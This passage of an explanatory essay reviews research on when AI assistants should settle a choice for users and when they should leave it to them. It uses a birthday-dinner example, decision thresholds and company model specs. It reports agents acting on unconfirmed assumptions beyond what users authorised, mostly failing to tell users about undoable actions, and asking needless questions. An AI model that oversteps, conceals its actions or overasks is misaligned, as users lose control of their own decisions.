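Behaviour on this test is also easy to change. In a later check, Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the company running a chatbot can add and that users often don't see. Models scored on average 30.1 points higher for leaving important decisions to the user when the prompt told them to support the user's autonomy than when it told them to follow requests directly. No other behaviour changed half as much. The gap was 51.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this is just models following the instruction, because the autonomy prompt specifically mentions not taking control of important decisions. Even so, two products built on the same model could differ more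 in this respect than two models from rival companies.

### What users hand over in real conversations

Tests with invented users can't show how often real people hand over decisions like these. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call the last two *value judgment distortion potential* and *action distortion potential*, and rated each on a four-level scale.

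| Level | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users clarify their own values | Users stay in charge and get help only with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion on values | Users ask for some direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | Users regularly ask the AI what is right or wrong | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions |
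| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgment | Users hand over many decisions in different areas of life |

Models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and wrote descriptions, which the researchers then grouped and summarised. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" is within one level of every rating except "none". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that people had rated moderate or severe on any of the study's measures.

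Severe cases were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations for both value judgments and actions. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users therefore hand over the most in the areas where the uncle's invitation would belong.

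Users asked for verdicts on partners and relatives ("am I wrong", "does he love me") and usually accepted them. With actions, the most common pattern was that users asked what to say to someone, got a complete message ready to send, and replied with something like "perfect". In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values, typically by sending an AI-drafted message they later regretted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They found no such signs for value judgments. The true figures are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

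None of this shows an assistant taking a decision that the user wanted to keep. Typically, the user asked the assistant to decide, often repeatedly. And because the scale for actions rises with how much a user hands over, a user who happily delegates a great deal could be rated severe. Sharma and colleagues recognise this problem, which is why they write of "potential" and say that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Those users may have enjoyed being flattered, or they may have wanted someone else to decide.

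The regretted messages do show that a person can delegate a choice and later feel it should have been theirs. In a chat, they still have to copy the message and send it, which gives them a last chance to reconsider. An assistant with access to their email could send it without giving them that chance.

### Gaps the assistant doesn't notice

An assistant has to notice a choice before it can leave it to the user. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested this in three deep research agents, systems that run many searches and then write a long report with sources. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had put to one of the agents over two weeks. In 176 cases, the final version of a question added something to the first version, usually its scope, a technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same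 kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks.

Even small omissions from a request could lead an agent to write about the wrong subject. One agent scored 0.83 on a question's checklist when asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsils, the agent wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs and scored 0.42.

A model sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could *ask* the user for clarification, *assume* something and say so, or be *unaware* and answer as if nothing was missing. The model's labels closely matched a human's on a sample. The table shows the range of results across the three benchmarks for questions from which Wen and colleagues had removed all three kinds of information.

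| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to use in a comparison, are the closest of the three to choices a user might want to make. When only these preferences were missing, no agent asked about them in more than 2.1% of runs on any benchmark. Their absence also mattered less, usually lowering quality only slightly.

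When all three kinds of information were missing, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, but the sources cited were no less likely to support the agents' claims. A user could therefore receive a well-sourced report that answers a different question from the one they meant. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they didn't notice anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only serious gaps, in which case stating the assumption didn't cause the larger drop.

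Each of these gaps has a correct answer, as "whichever restaurant my sister took us to" does, because the researchers had removed it from a complete question. The study therefore doesn't show whether an agent would recognise a reserved choice, one that the user hasn't made yet and wants to make. The agents also had little encouragement to ask, because their instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete and because users of DR Tulu have to submit every revision as a new question.

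### "I don't care" and "let me choose"

An agent that notices an open choice still has to work out whether the user wants to make it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes PROUR, a system that chooses at each step whether to act, ask the user or look something up. The researchers developed it on simulated customer-service tasks, where most of the missing information was in the company's records and asking the customer for it would have been a nuisance.

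The researchers needed labelled examples to tune and check the system. For tuning, they had a language model label 240 steps and then corrected its labels. The model followed written instructions with three labels, which in effect mean "look it up", "ask the user" and "go ahead". It had to use "ask the user" for any step where the user still had to choose between acceptable options. This applied even if the user had said "I don't care", "whatever is cheaper" or "surprise me", as long as only the choice remained.

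| What the user says about two restaurants | Who decides | What would serve the user | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't care" | The assistant, because the user is indifferent | Book either | Ask the user |
| "Surprise me" | The assistant, because the user trusts it | Choose carefully and keep it quiet | Ask the user |
| "Whatever is cheaper" | The user, who has already given the rule | Compare the prices and book | Ask the user |
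| "Let me choose" | The user | Show both and wait | Ask the user |

The label fits only the last row. In the other three, the user has already said everything the assistant needs, and a further question would give them back a choice they had just handed over. The label shows that the outcome depends on the user's wishes, which is true in every row, but not whether the user wants to be consulted. It also doesn't distinguish indifference from trust, so it can't show how much care the assistant should take.

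Better labels alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the system's measure of uncertainty has no place for indifference either. At each step PROUR imagines five versions of what the user might want and estimates the probability of each possible next action under every version. It then computes two quantities:

disagreement between versions = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five H values

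uncertainty within versions = average of the five H values

Here H is *entropy*, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. If the disagreement is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user. If not, it looks something up when the uncertainty within versions is above 0.20, and acts otherwise.

Suppose the user doesn't mind whether the table is round or long. If three of the imagined users want a round table and two want a long one, each with certainty, the disagreement is about 0.67 and PROUR asks the user. If the model correctly imagines that none of the five minds, and gives each table a probability of one half, the disagreement is zero but the uncertainty within versions is about 0.69. PROUR then searches for evidence, though no fact could settle the choice. It acts only if the model happens to favour the same table in nearly every version. In the terrace example,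 the imagined users would split between terrace and indoors, so PROUR would ask on Monday about a choice the user can't make until the forecast arrives.

Li and colleagues were trying to locate missing information, not to determine who should decide. Their system raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 28.2% and took fewer steps. They used the labels only to set the two thresholds and check the system's decisions, so a few questionable labels may have made little difference. But success in these tasks means reaching a goal set in advance for each simulated customer, so an agent that guessed a customer's choice correctly would score as well as one that let the customer make it.

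### Indifferent in words only

A model may also state correctly that a user is indifferent and then fail to choose accordingly. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, also from September, reports experiments in which models played a described user. The researchers changed one trait, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They left the user's colour preference out of the description, specified one, or specified that the user had none.

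If the description says that colour doesn't matter to a user, making that user more adventurous shouldn't make them pick orange more often, though they needn't pick each colour half the time. The researchers counted a failure whenever changing the trait moved the probability of picking an option by more than 15 percentage points. Five models failed in at most 3.6% of 477 test situations when the description gave a definite taste, but in between 37.7% and 76.3% when it said the user was indifferent. When asked directly, the models correctly reported that the user had no preference.

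If a user really doesn't mind which napkins they get, an assistant does no harm by picking bright ones because the user once went skydiving. It would do harm if it later treated its own pick as a sign of the user's taste. Basing choices on unrelated traits also matters for research, because many tests of assistants use models to play users, and a model playing an indifferent user may act as though it had preferences. In a simulated investment study, irrelevant colours on the funds' brochures changed the measured effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points, although the simulated investors supposedly had no preference between colours. The five models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger assistants may do better.

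### The same choice for two different users

None of these six studies tests whether an assistant behaves differently when the same open choice is delegated to it in one context and reserved for the user in another. AuthorizationBench varies the setting, the stakes and the pressure, but by design keeps the limits of the user's permission the same. Sturgeon and colleagues treat every important decision as one the model should leave to the user. The experiments on indifference come closest, because they keep the question fixed and vary the information the model has about the user. In those experiments, the user has a preference, has none or isn't described, but never asks to make the choice personally.

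Without such pairs, an assistant can score well by treating every request the same way. One that always left decisions to the user would do very well on Sturgeon and colleagues' test and would seldom overstep in AuthorizationBench, but it would frustrate anyone who had asked for a surprise. Of the six studies, only Li and colleagues' counts needless questions against an agent, by recording how many steps it takes.

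A paired test could use the same request, "book somewhere nice", from two users. In an earlier message, the first said that any restaurant on their street would do, and the second said that finding the restaurant was part of a present they were giving. An assistant would pass only if it booked a table for the first user and sent suggestions to the second. Labelling which user meant to keep the choice would be difficult, because an outside annotator sees only what the assistant sees and would have to guess from the same words. The users themselves would have to supply the labels before they found out what the assistant had done, and some would answer that they hadn't thought about it.

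## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

An assistant arranging the birthday dinner will often be unsure whether the user wants to choose the restaurant. It can choose one itself, ask the user, or leave the choice open and get on with the rest. Booking a restaurant takes the choice away from a user who meant to make it, while leaving it open disappoints a user who expected a table to be booked. Asking works fairly well for both users, but takes some of their time and attention.

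### Putting prices on the mistakes

Let *r* be the probability that the user meant to keep the choice. Let *W* be how bad it is for the assistant to settle a choice the user meant to keep, *B* how much a question bothers the user, and *D* how bad it is for a user who handed the choice over to find it still undecided.

| What the assistant does | Cost if reserved | Cost if delegated | Average cost |
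|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the choice | W | 0 | rW |
| Asks | B | B | B |
| Leaves it open | 0 | D | (1 − r)D |

The assistant should choose the option that does the least harm on average. Let *r* be the probability that the user means to keep the choice, and suppose the harm is 10 for taking over a reserved choice (*W*), 4 for handing back a delegated one (*D*) and 1 for asking (*B*). Settling the choice is best when 10*r* is less than 1, or *r* is below 0.1. Leaving it open is best when 4(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or *r* is above 0.75. In between, the assistant should ask. These numbers are illustrative, but they reflect a judgment that taking over a reserved choice is worse than handing back a delegated one. The assistant therefore has to be 90% sure that a choice is delegated before settling it, but only 75% sure that it is reserved before leaving it open.

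If a question would burden the user enough, the assistant should never ask it. When *r* is about 0.29, settling the choice and leaving it open both have a loss of about 2.9, and at any other value of *r* one of them has a loss below 2.9. Asking is therefore never the best option when its loss is more than 2.9, perhaps because the user is at a funeral. The assistant should then settle the choice if *r* is below 0.29 and leave it open otherwise.

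Eric Horvitz worked out thresholds of this kind in his 1999 paper "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces". His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it went ahead, asked first or did nothing. LookOut estimated what the user wanted done, whereas *r* concerns who the user wants to make the decision.

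### "A few options" and a sister

Suppose that one in five users who request a dinner want to choose the restaurant themselves. Before reading anything else, the assistant should set *r* at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A phrase's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely users are to write it if they mean to keep the choice than if they don't. If the ratio for "send me a few options" is 6, the odds become 1.5 and *r* becomes 0.6. If the user adds "I'll check with my sister", which has a ratio of 4, the odds become 6 and *r* rises to about 0.86.

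| Evidence | r | Cost of settling | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving open | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request for a dinner | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.2 | Ask |
| "Send me a few options" | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1 | 1.6 | Ask |
| "I'll check with my sister" as well | 0.86 | 8.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Leave open |

In the second row, asking adds very little to what the user requested. The assistant can send three restaurants and ask whether to book one. In the third row, it should send the restaurants and wait for the user to come back.

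Multiplying the ratios assumes the two remarks are independent evidence, and they may not be. Someone who plans to consult a sister needs options to show her, so the second remark partly repeats the first. It raises *r* above 0.75 only if its ratio is still at least 2 after the assistant accounts for the first. The ratios are also guesses, though an assistant that has worked for someone before could improve them by remembering which phrases that person used when they turned out to want to decide for themselves.

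### Defaults the user can change

The assistant can also reduce the harm of a wrong guess. For example, it can book a restaurant with free cancellation as a provisional default, then tell the user at once where it is and how to change it. If this cuts *W* from 10 to 2, the expected loss from settling is 2*r*, and the threshold for settling rises from 0.1 to 0.5. For the user who has said nothing about the restaurant, the expected loss is 0.4 with the default and 1 with a question, so the assistant should now go ahead. For the user who wrote "send me a few options", the expected loss with the default is 1.2, so asking is still slightly better.

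These figures hold only if the user hears about the default in time. Suppose the user has an even chance of reading the message before free cancellation ends, and the full cost of 10 applies if they don't. *W* then averages 6 and the threshold falls to 0.17, so the assistant should go back to asking the user who has said nothing.

Cancelling a default does not always undo the harm. A user who was looking forward to finding the restaurant as part of a present has already lost something once the assistant says it has found one. Inviting the uncle is even less suitable as a default, because withdrawing the invitation could hurt him more than never sending it.

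### Where the rule breaks down

*W* is the hardest number to estimate, and the threshold for settling depends directly on it. If *W* is 40 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.025. In the uncle's case, even the user would find it hard to say whether *W* is closer to 40 or 400. An assistant could therefore estimate *r* very accurately and still not know whether to act. The experiments on decision rights measured how much people value control, but only in gambles for money. Someone who agrees with Shiffrin might refuse to put any number on overriding a person's known wish to decide. This matters less in practice than it seems, because when the wish is known, *r* is close to 1 and the assistant would not settle under the rule anyway.

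*B* isn't constant either. If a dinner involves twenty small choices and each has a 15% chance of being reserved, an assistant following the rule would ask twenty questions, which no user would put up with. Putting them in one message would help, though the user might skim it and miss the question about the uncle.

For an unassigned choice, *r* has no correct value until a question prompts the user to form a view, and the wording can influence that view. "Who would you like to give the toast?" leaves the user to choose someone, while "Shall I ask your eldest sister to give the toast?" encourages a quick yes. If the dinner can go ahead without a decision, the assistant could reasonably leave the toast undecided and mention it once, near the date.

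Asking can also go against what the user wants. In his 2014 article "Choosing Not to Choose", Sunstein points out that people often prefer to leave decisions, such as those about health care or retirement plans, to someone they trust. Requiring them to choose anyway overrides their decision not to, so he considers it a form of paternalism, even when those who require it believe they are protecting freedom. The same objection would apply to an assistant that returns every decision to a busy user for the sake of the user's autonomy.

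Sunstein mainly objects to requiring people to choose, and much less to offering a choice they can decline in favour of a default. An assistant can therefore add "or I can pick" to its question, and should accept that answer if the user gives it. The objection also suggests that *D* may be too low, because it covers the inconvenience of not having a restaurant chosen but not the disregard for the user's decision to delegate. If *D* were 10, the same as *W*, the assistant should leave a choice open only when *r* is above 0.9.

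### Placeholders, shortlists and holds

Leaving a choice open takes some work, because other parts of the task may depend on it. The simplest method is a *placeholder*. For example, an invitation can give the date and time and promise the address later, and a programme can list a toast without naming a speaker. The gap should be easy to see, so that nobody prints the programmes before the speaker is confirmed. A placeholder is less useful if other people need the answer, such as guests waiting to book hotels near the restaurant.

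A shortlist is better when most of the work is in finding the options. The assistant should explain how the options differ, when each one expires and which options it left out. It can also recommend one, although many users will accept the recommendation, as players in the bargaining games usually accepted the advisor's proposals. If the user wants to form their own view, the assistant could withhold its recommendation until they ask.

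A *refundable hold* keeps an option available for a while. If the assistant holds both a terrace table and an indoor table, the restaurant may turn another party away, so the assistant should release the spare table as soon as the user decides.

A hold and a provisional default can look the same in the restaurant's booking system. But if the user does nothing, a hold expires and there is no table, while a default stands and dinner is at the restaurant the assistant chose. The user therefore needs to know which one the assistant has arranged.

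Leaving a choice open does more harm as its deadline approaches, even to users who want to decide. Suppose the last table for twelve will go at five o'clock, and missing it would mean a loss of 6 for any user. Leaving the restaurant open then means a loss of at least 6, whatever *r* is. Asking still means a loss of only 1 if the user is likely to answer by five. If they aren't, making a refundable booking and messaging them immediately means a loss of at most 2, even if they certainly meant to choose. They can still turn the table down that evening, whereas they couldn't choose it if it had gone to someone else.

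### A list of decisions for programmers

Programmers who use AI agents face the same problem, because a short description of a feature leaves many choices open and the agent usually makes them without mentioning them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, April 2026) presents a tool that lists these choices for the programmer to make.

Aporia runs inside a code editor. The programmer types a goal, such as limiting who can see papers submitted to a conference. The tool responds with yes/no questions, for example whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can also add decisions that Aporia didn't raise. Aporia writes tests to check each decision, and changes the program only when the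 programmer asks. It shows five questions at a time because early testers felt overwhelmed when it showed more and had to wait for questions when it showed fewer.

Kasibatla and colleagues asked 14 programmers to add two features to a conference website. Each programmer worked on one feature with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, for 25 minutes each. Both tools used the same model. The programmers then described the rules their features followed, without looking at the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared to 12.1% for Claude Code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code let anyone open the papers.

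Programmers also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, largely because Aporia keeps asking questions and Claude Code seldom does. This doesn't show that they wanted to make all those decisions, and four of them found some of the questions irrelevant. But nine said Aporia raised matters they hadn't thought of. Those choices were probably unassigned until Aporia asked about them, and the programmers seem to have been glad to be asked.

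Ratings of mental effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the tools. This suggests that a question adds little effort or frustration when users can answer it with a click, although a study of 14 people could easily miss a modest difference.

However, users can answer easy questions carelessly. One programmer admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and a careless yes looks the same in the Decision Bank as a considered one. Another would normally have rejected a limit on the number of reviewers, but accepted it because Aporia pointed out that the existing code already had one. The assistant can influence a decision through the information it attaches to a question, even when the user makes the decision.

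The sessions were short, and Kasibatla and colleagues chose tasks with many decisions, so they don't claim the method suits small, well-defined jobs. Three programmers found it hard to change direction partway through. The researchers compare this to *premature commitment*, where a tool makes people decide things before they are ready. Many participants said they would use Aporia for critical work or when unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. Someone planning a meal might similarly want a list of decisions for a wedding but find one tiresome for lunch with a friend.

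### Seen, answered or disclosed

A list of questions doesn't determine what an agent may do before it gets the answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, proposed a standard for this in November. Their main example is a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request assumes that there is only one such reservation. They call an act *licensed* if every assumption behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

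- The agent has *seen* that the assumption holds. It must be true in every situation that could have produced what the agent observed, as when a complete search finds one reservation.
- The user has *answered* a question about it, for example by naming the reservation to cancel.
- The agent has *disclosed* it to the user while the act can still be undone.

Zhao and colleagues apply the standard to facts in records, but it could also apply to who makes a choice. When an assistant picks a restaurant and books it, it assumes that the user is happy to let it choose. It has seen that this is true if the user wrote "any place on our street will do". Otherwise it can ask, or it can meet the third condition with a provisional default, by making a booking that the user can cancel and telling them about it.

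Unlike the decision rule, the standard doesn't depend on probabilities. An agent that is 97% sure of an assumption must still look or ask before doing something it can't undo, whereas the rule would let it go ahead if *W* were 10. The stricter approach seems right for a flight, because *W* is far more than 10 and a second search takes seconds. It also adds little work in small matters. An assistant that requests a round table only has to mention it in the confirmation message, as long as the restaurant can still change the table.

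Zhao and colleagues tested 36 older agents on 16 kinds of task with two matching records. The agents acted without asking in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, and in 54% when it listed only one but gave the total as two. In the second situation, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the other record and then never acted without asking. But when the search showed only the first match, with no sign of another they could ask about, even these models acted in at least 93% of runs.

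For 13 of the older agents, the researchers also made the action reversible and provided a tool to undo it. Agents that had held back before became more willing to act. However, of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those runs. These agents behaved as though the decision rule's threshold had risen to 0.5, but usually skipped the message that justifies raising it. If the user never hears about a booking, free cancellation is of little use, and *W* stays near 10.

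This was a single test and did not include the newest models. The researchers also measured disclosure roughly, by checking whether the agent's final message named both records or used a word such as "two" or "another". Still, the result gives developers a reason to build disclosure into the tool, for instance by having every refundable booking send the user a notice with a cancel button.

Zhao and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if more than one record fitted. This reduced how often agents acted on a record even though the search had counted a second, from 54% to 9% of runs. But it also made many agents less willing to act when only one record matched.

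The assistant also has to ask a question whose answer can settle the doubt. On customer-service tasks in which two customers shared a name and postcode, two of the newest models made 14 account changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the customers, and none followed an answer that could. Similarly, a yes to "Is this restaurant all right?" shows that the user accepts the restaurant, but not whether they had wanted to compare it with others.

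### When every possibility points the same way

AuthorizationBench's agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user, but many questions are unnecessary. According to *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent should act whenever at least one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility. In one example, a group is choosing an apartment and the agent is missing one of the group's preferences. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the agent has no reason to ask. It should ask only if each possibility has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them. If no action meets the requirements under any possibility, learning more about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

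The researchers tested this on 4,320 problems for which they could compute the correct decision. GPT-6-Astra was right on 92.6%, and 303 of its 321 errors came on problems where it could already have acted, as did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. Some of this caution seems to depend on how the task is presented. On a separate set of paired problems, GPT-6-Astra got both problems right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.3% when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain.

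For the dinner, this criterion works well when the only uncertainty is about the result. If the aunt may or may not bring her wheelchair, and the best restaurant has step-free access, the assistant can book without waiting to hear from her. But a user who wants to choose the restaurant as a present might pick the same place under every assumption about their tastes and still mind if the assistant booked it. The criterion covers this case only if the possibilities include "the user wants to choose", under which no booking by the assistant is acceptable. That possibility can almost never be ruled out, so an assistant that booked only when the booking was acceptable under every possibility would almost always ask. The assistant has to consider how likely the possibility is, which *r* measures.

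An assistant shouldn't treat missing information as permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what the user has authorised and which facts each authorisation depends on. If evidence or authority is missing, the agent has to obtain it before acting. The record also separates knowing a value from having permission to use it. For example, an agent may know that a flight now costs $120, but if the user set a limit of $100, it can't buy the ticket until they raise the limit.

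The system also avoids some needless questions. When a user changes one passenger's travel date, it cancels only the permissions that depended on that date and leaves the other passenger's booking alone. The agent must still get separate approval for some consequences, such as the $152 a user would lose by paying for a $348 ticket with a non-refundable $500 certificate. On airline and retail tasks, the system improved both safety and success rates with three models. But developers must write the rules for each kind of task in advance, which is easier for airline tickets than for a family party.

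### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that train assistants have published general guidance on these decisions. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds defaults on supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and a part on using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what they want.

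OpenAI gives the model considerable room to make assumptions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March before the revision, describes a model that fills in missing details while carefully controlling the side effects of its actions. The model should favour reversible steps and avoid bad surprises, but weigh this against finishing quickly. An earlier version, OpenAI (2025), illustrated the danger with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The model was supposed to consider which actions depended heavily on guesses about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate.

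*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage of the new version most relevant to reserved choices. Under that passage, a model may consider how the user would respond to more information or time to reflect, and may raise those considerations with them. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant that could have asked therefore cannot use "you would have said yes" as a general excuse. Even if a model correctly predicts that the user will invite the uncle, it has to leave the invitation to them. The passage helps less with the wine, because there the user has already decided to rely on the assistant's judgment.

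The revision also lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. A user can therefore tell the assistant to stop reporting small choices. This makes sense if they find the messages tiresome, but they would lose the notices that make a provisional default easy to correct.

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally and ask for clarification when it is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions that are theirs to make. It may voice disagreement but should then do the task the user's way. During long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste hours, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. But it should stop and wait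 before taking a potentially destructive action.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. For the dinner, both would often lead to the same conduct, such as a refundable booking and a clear message. They differ more in how a developer or user could object when something goes wrong. Someone whose assistant invited the uncle could cite OpenAI's sentence about predictions, while under Anthropic's approach they would have to argue that the assistant misjudged whose decision it was. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. "Book somewhere nice" would be a better example, because the right response depends on which user wrote it.
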